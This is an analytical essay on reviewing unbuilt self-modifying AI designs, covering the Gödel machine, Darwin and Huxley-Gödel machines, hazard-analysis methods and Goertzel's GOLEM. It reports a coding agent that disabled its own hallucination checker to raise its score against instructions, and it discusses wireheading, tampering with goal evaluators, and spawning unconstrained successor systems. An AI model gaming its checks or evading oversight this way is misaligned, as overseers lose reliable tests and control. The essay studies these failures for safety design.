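Checking a formal argument by computer catches errors that careful readers miss. In 1970 Kurt Gödel showed colleagues a short formal argument for the existence of God. When Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo later ran it through automated theorem provers, one found that Gödel's original axioms contradict each other, which means anything can be proved from them. A slightly different version by the logician Dana Scott passed. That doesn't settle whether God exists, because the argument depends on an undefined notion of a "positive property", and no proof assistant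 can check whether anything in the world corresponds to it.

The literature on embedded agents has errors of this kind too. Wyeth published a theorem that an agent with nearly correct beliefs about its own future behaviour will act nearly optimally. He later marked it as "currently broken" because one of the lemmas relied on estimates that could be too low for actions the agent wouldn't normally take. A proof assistant would have rejected the lemma, and would probably also have exposed the missing soundness assumption in Schmidhuber's Theorem 4.1.

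A proof assistant, however, accepts any hypothesis, even one that gives away the conclusion. Wyeth criticises an earlier paper on agents that predict their own behaviour for assuming that the agent is "reasonable off-policy", which in his view comes close to assuming what the paper sets out to prove. He gives the example of an agent that wants to reach another island and swims very well. It isn't sure that it would choose to swim rather than sink after jumping in, so it stays on the shore and never finds out. The assumption excludes such cases by building in the knowledge that the agent will swim. The example reveals this problem, which a formal check of the proof would have missed.

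The reviewer can also use the proof assistant to test the definitions, with two small extra theorems. One should show that at least one interesting machine meets all the hypotheses, because otherwise the main theorem applies to no machine of interest. The other should establish whether a machine that never changes itself also satisfies the conclusion. If it does, the guarantee is vacuous.

### Asking everyone

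In June 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, posted *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* on OpenReview, where readers could comment publicly. The paper describes an unbuilt architecture with six modules, including a world model that predicts the results of actions and a "configurator" that prepares the other modules for each task. It reports no experiments, and LeCun presented it as a statement of his vision.

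Open review works best for finding out what the author and the reviewer don't know. Schmidhuber, for instance, responded that his laboratory had published most of LeCun's main ideas between 1990 and 2015. Whoever deserves the credit, this sort of comment is useful to a reviewer because someone may have already built part of the design and left results to examine.

Nobody assigns the commenters their work, so they write about what interests them. A dispute over who had an idea first may attract more attention than a missing definition. LeCun's paper leaves open how the configurator would learn to break a task into smaller goals. Much depends on this, but no commenter is obliged to pursue it. A famous author will get many comments and an unknown one may get none, so a lack of comments is not evidence for or against the design.

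An author can get more useful reviews by asking specific questions, such as "Is there a way to change the record without going through the gate?", and by replying to objections in writing with a new, numbered version. Later reviewers can then see which objections led to changes. Measuring how often such expert judgments are right requires evidence from ideas that somebody later built.

### What engineers do before construction

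Engineers routinely review things that don't exist yet, and two of their methods transfer fairly well to proposals for self-modifying AI. One is the Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method, which Rick Kazman, Mark Klein and Paul Clements describe in *ATAM: Method for Architecture Evaluation* (2000). The people who will build, use and pay for a system write down scenarios, each with an event, the conditions at the time and the response they want. They rank the scenarios, and the reviewers trace the most important ones through the architecture to find decisions that strongly affect a quality such as speed, especially those that improve one quality but worsen another.

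The report's main example is a battlefield control system that a contractor was still building. One commander's computer coordinated the soldiers' machines, and another machine served as a backup. More backups would make the system more likely to survive an attack, but keeping them up to date would put more traffic on slow radio links. The customer therefore had to weigh reliability against speed when choosing the number of backups.

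For the coding assistant that retrains itself every month, a reviewer might imagine that most users stop writing tests during a retraining run. The assistant should then keep its current version and tell its operator, but tracing the scenario through the design may show that the gate scores new versions on whatever tests are left.

The other method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. It starts with the losses people want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. The analysts then draw a diagram of who or what controls what, and what information comes back. For each command in the diagram, they consider four ways it could cause harm, then look for reasons each might happen. By Leveson's account, analysts who applied STPA to the American missile defence system found so many unrecognised routes to an accidental launch that fixing them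 delayed the programme by about six months.

Here are the four questions for the coding assistant's gate and its command "adopt the new version":

| How the command can cause harm | Example |
|---|---|
| The gate doesn't give it when it should. | The current version has a security hole, but the gate rejects the repaired version for solving two fewer tasks. |
| The gate gives it when it shouldn't. | The new version solves more tasks and sometimes deletes users' files. |
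| The gate gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order. | The gate adopts the new version before the backup of the old one is complete. |
| It stops too soon or continues too long. | Installation breaks off halfway and leaves new parameters with old code. |

The first row is easy to overlook because most theorems about gates treat a rejected change as a lost opportunity. If the current version is already doing harm, rejecting a repair prolongs the harm.

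Neither method gives probabilities, and both depend on what the reviewers can imagine. Both also assume that the system will operate with the architecture shown in the diagram. A self-modifying system may change that architecture, for example by adding a route that bypasses the gate. The analysis therefore covers only the first version, unless the specification forbids such changes or requires a new analysis before each one.

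### An order of work

The reviewer should first separate the architectural claims from the empirical ones. It then makes sense to begin with quick methods that can end the review, and to leave slower ones until the design has stopped changing. The times below are rough guesses for one reviewer or a small team assessing a paper of about fifty pages.

| Order | Method | Effort | A result that can end the review or send the paper back |
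|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rename the components | Hours | The main argument no longer follows, and the author can't supply the missing premise. |
| 2 | Look for a part as hard as the whole | Hours | The part would have to do something that no program can do. |
| 3 | Put the machine inside its world | A day or two | The design can't represent an ordinary event, such as a hardware fault, that would make it fail. |
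| 4 | Look for failure stories and repair the design | Days to weeks | Every repair brings back an earlier failure. |
| 5 | Compare rivals on fixed criteria | Days | A rival does at least as well on every criterion and needs fewer missing parts. |
| 6 | Invite open comments | Weeks of waiting | Somebody has already built or refuted the central part. |
| 7 | Run ATAM or STPA | Weeks for a team | A serious hazard has no remedy within the architecture. |
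| 8 | Check the proof by computer | Weeks to months | The proof fails, or holds only under a hypothesis that no real machine could meet. |

Open comments require little effort from the reviewer but take a long time to arrive, so the author should post the paper as soon as renaming has made it clear what each part is supposed to do. ATAM and STPA are worth the effort only if somebody seriously intends to build the system. The computer check comes last because even a small repair to the design can change the definitions, which would mean redoing much of the formal work. The computer check should move up to third if the whole case for the design is a single theorem, as it is for the Gödel machine.

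## How well do judgments made on paper hold up once a design is built?

Reviewers of unbuilt designs rarely find out whether they were right, because most of these designs don't get built. Some evidence comes from studies of how well experts judge ordinary AI research ideas before anyone tries them, and from systems modelled on the Gödel machine that several groups have built.

### Forty-three ideas before and after execution

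Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas that expert reviewers had already scored. The ideas were new ways of prompting language models, for example to reduce bias or avoid factual errors. Human experts wrote 19 of them, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the other 24. Each researcher chose some topics and received a random idea from one of them, without knowing whether a person or a machine had produced it. They could adjust the experiments but not the proposed method. After an average of 103 hours' work, they each submitted code and a short paper, and 58 expert reviewers scored the results without knowing where the ideas came from.

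The table gives average scores out of 10:

| | Expert ideas, before | Expert ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored significantly higher than the expert ideas before execution. Afterwards they scored lower than the expert ideas on every measure, although with only 43 projects this reversal could be due to chance. The AI ideas' scores fell more than the expert ideas' scores did, and that difference is statistically significant on all four measures.

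The average scores for the expert ideas were stable, but an average can stay the same even if reviewers misjudge most of the individual ideas. The correlation between expected and actual effectiveness was 0.02 for expert ideas and 0.17 for AI ideas. For the overall score, it was 0.16 and −0.09 respectively. These figures are imprecise because, with 24 ideas, a measured correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true one of about 0.5. Different people also scored the ideas before and after, and disagreement between reviewers weakens any correlation. The study therefore found little sign that reviewers could predict how well individual ideas would work, but it can't rule out a moderate ability to do so.

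The reviewers' comments help explain the fall. Before execution, many assumed that the method would work and scored the idea on that assumption. One wrote that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict" and that the paper would be solid if the experiments succeeded. After execution, reviewers looked at the measured performance and also noticed missing comparisons and high computing requirements that earlier reviewers had almost entirely overlooked. A few problems were visible on paper. One AI idea, for instance, relied on a dataset that doesn't exist.

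### Choosing the better of two ideas

Review scores depend partly on taste, but Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) set a task with a definite answer in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They took pairs of competing methods from published papers, removed the results, and asked which method had won on most of the paper's benchmarks.

Wen and colleagues recruited 25 experts, five for each of five topics, to predict which method would do better in each of 45 pairs about language models. The experts spent about nine minutes on each pair. The majority vote of the five was right for 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), about the same as chance. Counting only the most accurate expert on each topic raises this to 60.0%, but Wen and colleagues identified those experts from their results on the same pairs, so the figure is an upper limit. The experts mostly agreed with one another,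 so a reviewer can't take agreement as a sign of accuracy. Mathematical complexity also tended to mislead them in pairs where the more complex method had lost.

A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and given a tool for finding related papers picked the winning idea in 64.4% of the same 45 pairs and in 77% of a larger set of 1,585. The leading models of the time scored close to 50% without this training. Wen and colleagues call this no better than random guessing, which is a little harsh because they counted a model as right only if it picked the winning idea in both orders of presentation. Guessing at random separately for each order would meet that standard only a quarter of the time. Newer models may well do better.

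The trained system also predicted whether a new method would beat its baseline in 33 pairs built from unpublished ideas. It was right for 21 of them, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least this well about 8% of the time, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small trained models can match or beat frontier models at a similar task, but it doesn't establish how much their rankings would help researchers choose what to try.

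### Do these results carry over to self-modifying designs?

The experts in both studies were judging empirical claims, so their poor record casts the most doubt on predictions such as "this approach will probably outperform the alternatives", which often end reviews of unbuilt designs. It doesn't cast doubt on architectural claims, such as "the gate tests every change".

The reviewer's task is easier than the experts' in some ways. Both methods in each of Wen and colleagues' pairs were good enough to appear in a published table, so the pairs excluded the worst ideas. Nine minutes is also a short time, and nobody in that study spent days constructing failure stories or checking a proof. The methods in the previous section might therefore be more accurate, but no comparable study has measured this.

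Self-modifying systems are also harder to judge on paper than prompting methods. A prompting method succeeds or fails within a few weeks on a fixed benchmark, while a self-modifying system may do well for fifty changes and fail on the next. Its later behaviour depends on its earlier changes, so errors in a forecast can accumulate. The trained model had thousands of past comparisons to learn from, but there are few finished self-modifying designs with known outcomes.

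Forecasts of how well a self-modifying design will perform are probably no more reliable than the forecasts in these studies.

 

### Where the attempt to build a Gödel machine stood

Schmidhuber's own group tried to build the machine. Bas Steunebrink, a postdoctoral researcher there, published papers on the project with Schmidhuber in 2011 and 2012, and described where it stood in an October 2013 interview, Muehlhauser's *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*.

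One technical problem Steunebrink considered solved was how to let a running program inspect and change itself at any moment. His system, Sleight, divides its work into tiny blocks and allows an interruption between any two, which gave about 50 million opportunities per second on an ordinary desktop computer. Code running in Sleight can read and alter its own variables, source code and the list of procedures it is currently carrying out. A program can cripple itself this way, but it can't crash the underlying system.

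The reasoning part was unfinished. Steunebrink was still encoding Sleight's operating rules in a form that a program inside Sleight could use. These encoded rules correspond roughly to the hardware axioms in Schmidhuber's specification. He named Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle. He also didn't know how well existing theorem provers would work, because they normally assume that what they reason about doesn't change, and here it would include the prover's own changing state. He reported no case in which the machine had proved that a rewrite would be useful.

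This fits Michael Zhang's judgment that nearly all the difficulty is in the proof searcher. The group had built the machinery for self-modification, but not a searcher that could identify which modifications were worth making.

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) states that a feasible implementation "remained elusive until the advent of powerful LLM agents". The best-known of the new systems avoided the problem Steunebrink was working on, rather than solving it, by dropping the requirement of proof.

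### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) that proving that most changes to an AI system are beneficial is impossible in practice. For example, an extra tool for running tests could confuse a coding agent whose language model had learned to work differently, even though the tool might seem certain to help. Their system therefore tries each change on a set of programming tasks. McDermott's advice about names is useful here, because the system is called a "Gödel machine" but has no proof searcher and no theorem about its changes.

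The system starts with one simple coding agent, which consists of a fixed language model and some editable Python code. In each round it goes through these steps:

1. It picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants.
2. That agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code.
3. The system tests the new agent, first on 10 tasks and then on more if the agent can still edit code.
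4. Any agent that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The fourth step makes the gate very permissive. Scores affect which agents the system develops further, but a new agent doesn't have to be an improvement to be kept. The agents can't change the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive.

A run of 80 rounds on SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source Python projects, took about two weeks. A second run used Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved:

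| Test | Starting agent | Best agent found |
|---|---:|---:|
| SWE-bench | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Polyglot, the 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0 | 38.0 |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| Polyglot, with the agent developed on SWE-bench | 14.2 | 28.9 |
| SWE-bench, with the agent developed on Polyglot | 20.0 | 24.5 |
| SWE-bench, with a newer language model | 19.0 | 59.5 |

The changes included finer control over editing files and making several attempts at a task, then choosing the best. Many of the gains carried over to tasks and models that were not used in the search, so the system had learned more than the quirks of one test. Progress slowed when the original agent made all the edits, which suggests that the improved agents were better at improving agents.

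On Polyglot, the gain shrank from 24 points on the search tasks to 16.5 on the full benchmark. Such a drop is expected after picking the best of many noisy scores, although chance variation in a sample of 50 tasks could produce a gap this large by itself.

The best SWE-bench agent also had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents. Some of the difference may be measurement noise. If the dips were real, a gate that required an improvement at every step, as the Statistical Gödel Machine does, would have rejected the ancestors that led to the best agent. In principle, Schmidhuber's target theorem would not have rejected them, since it compares total future reward and allows a temporary loss.

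### An agent that disabled its own test

In another experiment, Zhang, Hu and colleagues asked the system to fix a fault in its agents. When given very long input, the language model sometimes wrote out a fake tool call with made-up results instead of running the tool. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to the log whenever a real tool ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call.

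One agent actually reduced the problem of invented results and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another scored 2.0 after two modifications by deleting the code that added the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The model could still invent results, but the checker could no longer detect them.

The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents during self-modification, and they report that this sort of cheating was more common when the code was visible. But a gap remained, because the checker relied on evidence produced by the agent's own code, which the agent could edit. A reviewer could have found this gap in the design by tracing where the checker gets its information and asking whether the agent can alter it. Predicting how soon an agent would exploit it would have been much harder.

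### Good scores and weak descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on an explicit assumption that an agent that does better on coding tasks will also be better at improving itself, since self-improvement is itself a coding task. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's score is often a poor guide to how good its descendants will be, in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR.

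Suppose one agent solves 30 of 60 tasks with a complicated set of special rules, and another solves 25 with simple code. The second agent could still have better descendants, because its code may be much easier for later agents to build on.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent by the combined benchmark results of its descendants. The full measure would include descendants that don't exist yet, so the system estimates it from those it has already produced. The system outperformed earlier self-improving coding agents on both SWE-bench and Polyglot while using fewer hours of computing. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists its score on a 60-task selection from SWE-bench as 56.7%, against 50.0% for the Darwin Gödel Machine. The two systems used different language models and sets of tasks, so these figures alone don't establish which search method is better.

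Wang, Piękos and colleagues, who include Schmidhuber, also connect the measure to the original design. They show that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew the measure's true value could simulate a Gödel machine. This makes sense, because a rewrite's value in the target theorem also includes the value of the later rewrites it makes possible. The design already used the right quantity more than twenty years earlier, but only experiments could show how far an ordinary test score differs from it.

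### Unsafe programs that stayed in use

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) examined what happens after a self-improving system accepts a change that later proves unsafe. Language models repeatedly edited programs that carry out requests only if the user has permission. The edits were meant to make the programs run more efficiently without allowing forbidden actions or refusing permitted ones.

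A program might check permission before every action, and an editor might reduce the number of checks by storing the answer and checking again only when the user's access token changes. The edited program passes all the tests. Later, the service lets one user's permission depend on another's. If the second user loses permission, the first should lose it too, but the first user's token doesn't change. The edited program therefore keeps acting without permission, while the original program would still be correct.

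The researchers introduced a change of this kind partway through 48 runs, using the Darwin Gödel Machine's procedures for choosing parents and updating the archive. In 22 runs, the system kept selecting an unsafe program because that program had scored highly before the change, even though the archive also contained a correct one. Retesting the stored programs under the new rules led to a correct choice in all 48 runs, as measured by the original tests. However, 6 of the 48 choices were still unsafe on new combinations of events, which those tests did not cover.

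A second problem arose even when the rules stayed the same. Many systems keep the current program if the gate rejects every candidate. In 14 cases, the current program and both proposed replacements failed the tests, so a system that kept its current program went on running one that the tests had shown to be unsafe. Going back to the original program restored safety in all 14 cases.

The editor also repaired more programs when it edited the original code instead of the current code. Of 42 unsafe programs, 14 were still unsafe after six rounds of editing the current code, compared with only one when the editor worked from the original. This advantage varied considerably between language models.

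With full testing throughout, the final programs in the main experiment were all correct and still cut running costs by more than 43% on average, not counting the cost of the tests. The researchers deliberately chose a change that would break the stored answers, so the 22 failures in 48 runs do not show how often this happens in practice. They also always had a correct original program to return to, which a new design may not have.

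### Checking the description against the program

Most of these results come from the people who built the systems, and a builder's account of a program can be misleading even when the program exists. The classic case is AM, which Douglas Lenat described in his 1976 doctoral thesis. AM started with about a hundred simple mathematical concepts and used a few hundred rules of thumb to look for interesting new ones. It arrived at prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, apparently through a simple, uniform mechanism.

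In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna compared Lenat's claims with AM itself. They found that the program was less uniform than his account suggested, and that some of its discoveries depended partly on special-purpose code that the account left obscure. AM's results were impressive, but other researchers couldn't tell from the written account what had produced them. That same year, Lenat and John Seely Brown attributed much of AM's success to the close fit between mathematics and Lisp, the programming language AM used to represent its concepts.

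A reviewer who had judged AM from the thesis would therefore have assessed a somewhat different program. Zhang, Hu and colleagues have released the Darwin Gödel Machine's code, so others can make the comparison that Ritchie and Hanna made. The safety study has already run parts of the code unchanged.

### What had analysis on paper anticipated?

| Finding | Anticipated on paper? |
|---|---|
| Builders gave up on proving that changes are useful. | Yes. The cost of proof search and Löb's theorem both pointed this way. |
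| Tests can find useful changes that nobody has proved useful. | Schmidhuber doubted that people could do much without proofs. Ordinary engineering suggested otherwise. |
| An agent raised its score by disabling the test. | Yes, as a general danger. |
| The gain was smaller on the full benchmark than on the search tasks. | Yes, including a formula for the expected overstatement. |
| High-scoring agents can have weak descendants. | Theory raised the question but could not answer it. |
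| Old scores kept unsafe programs in use. | Partly. Statistical guarantees assume stable conditions, but the theorems about gates don't cover an archive of old programs. |
| Rejecting every candidate left an unsafe program running. | Yes, by hazard analysis, though not by most theorems about gates. |
| Repairs worked better when they started from the original program. | No. |

The table probably makes paper analysis look better than it was, because earlier warnings are easy to find once a failure is known, and the table leaves out warnings about failures that haven't appeared. For example, the procrastination paradox hasn't appeared in any of these built systems, though none of them reasons about its own proofs. A fair test would require reviewers to write down their predictions before construction and count the misses as well as the hits.

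Most of the warnings that came true were about kinds of failure, while most of the surprises involved the size of an effect or interactions between the system's parts.

### Is it worth analysing idealised designs?

Some researchers think that analysing machines like the original Gödel machine is a poor use of time. Every system described above that produced useful rewrites worked without proofs, and Löb's theorem does not directly apply to such systems. Steunebrink himself was "not too optimistic" about writing an "ultimate algorithm", starting it and waiting for results. He expected that people would have to raise an AI system rather like a child, testing and correcting it regularly. In 2016 the foundation Open Philanthropy funded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where much of the work on self-trust was done, but said it had strong reservations about the institute's research.

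Defenders often point to chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine with unlimited time could play perfectly by working through every possible continuation. Nobody could build that machine, but the description made clear what a practical program had to approximate, and a computer beat the world champion in 1997. The Huxley-Gödel Machine gives this view some support because its measure approximates something the idealised machine would take into account. Analysis can also warn builders early. Steunebrink listed Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle before his machine had a working proof searcher.

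The comparison with chess is limited because chess has fixed rules and an agreed definition of winning, while a self-modifying system works in a changing world with a score that may not measure what people want. "Huxley-Gödel Machine" also needed data from built agents to show that an agent's score does not reliably predict how well its descendants perform. Running the Darwin Gödel Machine for two weeks answered questions about useful rewrites that a decade of theory had left open.

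But that experiment was possible because the system was weak enough to run safely in an isolated environment. The researchers who ran it are confident that their work was never unsafe, but they warn that scaled-up versions could be. The case for analysis gets stronger as trials become more dangerous, and it also depends on which part of the design is analysed. The work on self-trust lost much of its practical relevance when builders replaced proofs with tests, but the work on gates did not. Chen and colleagues observe in their survey that self-improvement has been strongest where the check on each change is most reliable. Formal verifiers are the most reliable checks, and a system's evaluation of itself is the least reliable.

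## What does a complete assessment of one proposal look like?

GOLEM, the goal-preserving design that Goertzel published in 2014, is a good subject for a complete assessment. Its name stands for Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture.

Goertzel (2008) wrote about "goal drift", the loss of a system's goals through repeated self-modification, and warned that his equations didn't prove anything. Goertzel (2010), in *Chinese Parent Theorem*, then specified the parts of a system meant to prevent goal drift. An assessment should state which version of a design it covers. This one covers the 2010 specification and the claims in the 2014 abstract, so the verdict could change if the parts are different in the 2014 article.

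### One self-change, step by step

The design has seven parts:

| Part | What it does | Can the system replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Goal Evaluator | Scores possible futures, including the system's own internal state, by how well they fulfil the goal | No, it sits outside the system |
| Historical Repository | Stores past actions, internal states and information about the surroundings | Not specified |
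| Operating Program | Controls what the system does | Yes |
| Predictor | Estimates the odds that a given operating program leads to a given future | Yes |
| Searcher | Looks for programs that do well on a given objective | Yes |
| Tester | Rates Predictors by how well they would have predicted the recorded past | No |
| Metaprogram | Runs the searches, installs the winners and divides computing time between them | No |

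The Searcher is the proposer. The gate consists of the Metaprogram, the Goal Evaluator and the Predictor, so the system can replace one of the three parts of its own gate.

Imagine a GOLEM system that runs a greenhouse. Its Goal Evaluator gives 100 to a future with a good harvest, 40 to one with a poor harvest, and 0 to any future in which the system has altered its fixed parts. A change to the Operating Program then goes like this:

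1. The Metaprogram asks the Searcher for a program that would score higher than the current one, $P_0$.
2. The Searcher returns a candidate, $P_1$.
3. The Predictor estimates the odds of each future. For $P_0$ it gives a 60% chance of a good harvest and 40% of a poor one. For $P_1$ it gives 80% and 15%, and a 5% chance that the fixed parts get altered.
4. The Goal Evaluator scores the futures.
5. The Metaprogram works out the expected score of each program,

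$$S(P) = \sum_W \Pr(W \mid P)\, G(W),$$

where $W$ is a possible future and $G(W)$ its score. $P_0$ gets $60 + 16 = 76$ and $P_1$ gets $80 + 6 + 0 = 86$, so the Metaprogram installs $P_1$.

The other replaceable parts go through similar contests. A new Predictor wins if the Tester rates it higher, and a new Searcher wins if it finds programs that the Predictor rates higher.

### What does Goertzel claim?

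| Claim | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A new Operating Program takes over only if it has the highest expected score found. | Architectural | The Metaprogram makes the choice. |
| The fixed parts put no limit on how complex the rest can become. | Architectural | The specification sets no maximum size for the replaceable programs. |
| The system keeps its meta-architecture while it pursues its goal. | Conditional | The Goal Evaluator must work correctly, and nobody may interfere with the hardware. |
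| The system won't wirehead, i.e. raise its own score directly instead of achieving its goal. | Conditional | Goertzel derives this from the previous claim. |
| The design works with many different AI systems. | Empirical | The parts may fit together and still perform badly. |
| The system becomes radically more intelligent. | Empirical | The Searcher has to find much better programs. |
| The system is probably beneficial and almost surely not destructive. | Empirical | The 2014 abstract gives these as aims of the work, not results. |

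A guarantee of goal preservation alone would be empty, since a greenhouse controller that never changes also keeps its goal. The design is interesting because it combines goal preservation with radical improvement, but in the 2010 specification Goertzel argues only for goal preservation.

### The argument in six premises

Goertzel calls a system "steadfast" if it continues to pursue the same goals over a long period. He conjectured that one could prove this of his design from two assumptions, that the Goal Evaluator does its job correctly and that no one tampers with the hardware. Written out in full, the argument seems to need six premises:

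1. The Goal Evaluator scores every future as the original goal requires, and goes on doing so.
2. It scores futures with altered fixed parts so low that no other gain makes up for them.
3. The Predictor accurately estimates what a candidate program will lead to, including any effect on the fixed parts.
4. The Tester can recognise accurate Predictors from their performance on past records.
5. The Metaprogram installs only the program with the highest expected score.
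6. Nothing else can change the Goal Evaluator, the Tester, the Metaprogram or the hardware.

If all six premises hold, the system keeps pursuing its original goal, however much it changes itself. Premise 5 is part of the specification, but the other five are bridging assumptions, and each could be false.

### Who judges the futures?

The Goal Evaluator is a function that takes a description of a world and returns a number. Only its name suggests that the number correctly measures how well that world meets the goal. Goertzel thought that getting this right was the really hard problem. As the world changes, the details of a goal have to change while keeping to its spirit, and the spirit of a goal is subjective.

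A Goal Evaluator built like the rest of the system needs its own evaluator, which needs another, and so on. Goertzel saw that the series has to end with something different, such as a person, hard-wired code or a computer system that combines the wishes of many people. Hard-wired code would preserve the goal even after it had stopped making sense. If people's combined wishes set the goal, Premise 1 is false by design, because the system would influence those people and Goertzel expected it to evolve away from the original human goals.

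A human evaluator has worked on a small scale. Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s, revised its own rules of thumb, but Ren and colleagues note that its success depended heavily on a user who interpreted the output and removed unproductive rules. The user could do this because EURISKO was simple enough to follow. Goertzel wants GOLEM to keep its goals even after its creators can no longer understand most of it, and a human evaluator would be least able to help at that stage.

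Another problem is that the Goal Evaluator stays the same while the system keeps replacing the Predictor, which describes futures to it. A much better Predictor may describe the world in terms that the Goal Evaluator was not built to process, and the specification includes no way to translate them.

Premise 2 fails in the greenhouse example. The Goal Evaluator gives no points for a future with altered fixed parts, but the better harvest outweighs the 5% risk of altering them, so the Metaprogram accepts $P_1$. If twenty successive changes each carried an independent 5% risk, the fixed parts would have about a 36% chance of surviving them all. To make the Metaprogram reject $P_1$, the Goal Evaluator would have to score altered futures below −200. A designer could choose an enormous penalty, but then tiny errors in the Predictor's estimate of the risk would determine which changes the system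 accepts, and it might reject nearly every useful one.

### What can a record of the past test?

The Tester backtests each Predictor by checking how well it would have forecast past events. Suppose the Repository holds 10,000 hours of greenhouse records in which the system never touched its Goal Evaluator. One Predictor recognises programs that would tamper with the Goal Evaluator, and another treats the Goal Evaluator as fixed. Both fit the records equally well, so the Tester can't distinguish them, but only the first would warn the Metaprogram about a program that tampers.

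This gap is serious because the Searcher is meant to find unusual programs that score well. The less a candidate resembles programs that have already run, the less useful the records are for checking the Predictor's accuracy on it. The Metaprogram also picks the candidate with the highest score, which favours programs that the Predictor overrates.

A program could also falsify the records by covering the greenhouse cameras with pictures of ripe tomatoes, like the thief in the diamond-vault example. The Tester compares forecasts with records, so a Predictor that forecasts camera images does as well as one that forecasts tomatoes. If the Predictor reports a good harvest whenever the images show one, the program that covers the cameras scores 100. When a reader of the 2010 post said that someone should first prove such a system won't wirehead, Goertzel replied that it could wirehead only by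 changing its meta-architecture or its Goal Evaluator, but covering the cameras doesn't alter any fixed part of the system. Yampolskiy's survey of the problem, finished in 2013, concluded that wireheading in sufficiently capable self-improving systems was still unsolved, although many people thought such machines would choose not to do it.

The specification also does not define who can write to the Repository. If the Operating Program can add false records, it can influence which Predictor the Tester prefers.

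### Can the fixed parts stay fixed?

GOLEM protects its fixed parts by hard-wiring them and by including their preservation in its goal. The second protection is needed only if the hard-wiring can be changed. In that case, it depends on the Predictor detecting a threat and the Goal Evaluator penalising it enough, so it is only as reliable as premises 1 to 4.

An Operating Program could also leave every fixed part unchanged and write a second AI system that has no Goal Evaluator and runs on a rented computer. GOLEM would still be steadfast, but the second system might be more powerful. Hard-wiring can't prevent this, because it applies only to the original machine.

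Goertzel has since criticized this approach. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), he lists immutable components and guardian systems among the methods he doesn't expect to work for AI at or above human level. He argues that the adaptable parts of a system will often find ways around the fixed ones, and that a system that deals with people can ask, bribe or negotiate with them to change what was supposed to be unchangeable. He adds that a guardian helps only if its own motives are right. These points apply to GOLEM's hard-wired parts and external evaluator, whether or not he had GOLEM in mind.

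### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

The argument for GOLEM also relies on an older idea, that a system with a goal has a reason to keep it. Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard proved that a certain kind of agent won't change its utility function if it modifies itself only for a strict gain. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues found that the conclusion depends on how the agent values its own future changes.

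In their model, every action has two components. One affects the world, and the other selects the agent's next utility function or its next policy (its rule for choosing actions). They compare three agents that calculate an action's value differently. A hedonistic agent scores the future with whatever utility function it will have by then. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function but assumes it will keep acting as it does now. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but correctly predicts how a modified version of itself would act.

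Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets the agent submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. To put numbers on this, suppose a win is worth 1 and anything else 0, and each later game counts 90% as much as the one before. An endless run of wins is worth $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \cdots = 10$. Suppose also that the agent now wins 60% of its games, but would win 10% after the rewrite because it would have no reason to play well.

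| Agent | Value of keeping its utility function | Value of the rewrite | What it does |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Rewrites itself |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | May do either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Keeps its utility function |

The hedonistic agent counts every later game as a 1 because it uses its new utility function to score them. The ignorant agent expects to keep winning 60% of its games whether or not it rewrites itself, so it could do so by accident. Only the realistic agent predicts that its successor would lose.

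Everitt and colleagues prove general versions of all three results. They admit it is "nearly tautological" that realistic agents do well by their original utility function, because that is what they maximise. More informatively, the theorem also shows that every policy a realistic agent switches to will act optimally by the original function, at least in the situations that arise. Hibbard had shown only that a non-modifying policy is among the best ones, whereas Everitt and colleagues show that all the best policies are essentially non-modifying, even if the agent breaks ties arbitrarily.

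### Which agent does GOLEM resemble?

GOLEM is meant to be realistic. It scores predicted futures, including its own internal programs, with a Goal Evaluator that doesn't change, so it isn't hedonistic. However, a builder could easily make it hedonistic by mistake. If the system maximises the numbers the Goal Evaluator will report later, instead of those the present Goal Evaluator gives to predicted futures, it gains by tampering with the Goal Evaluator.

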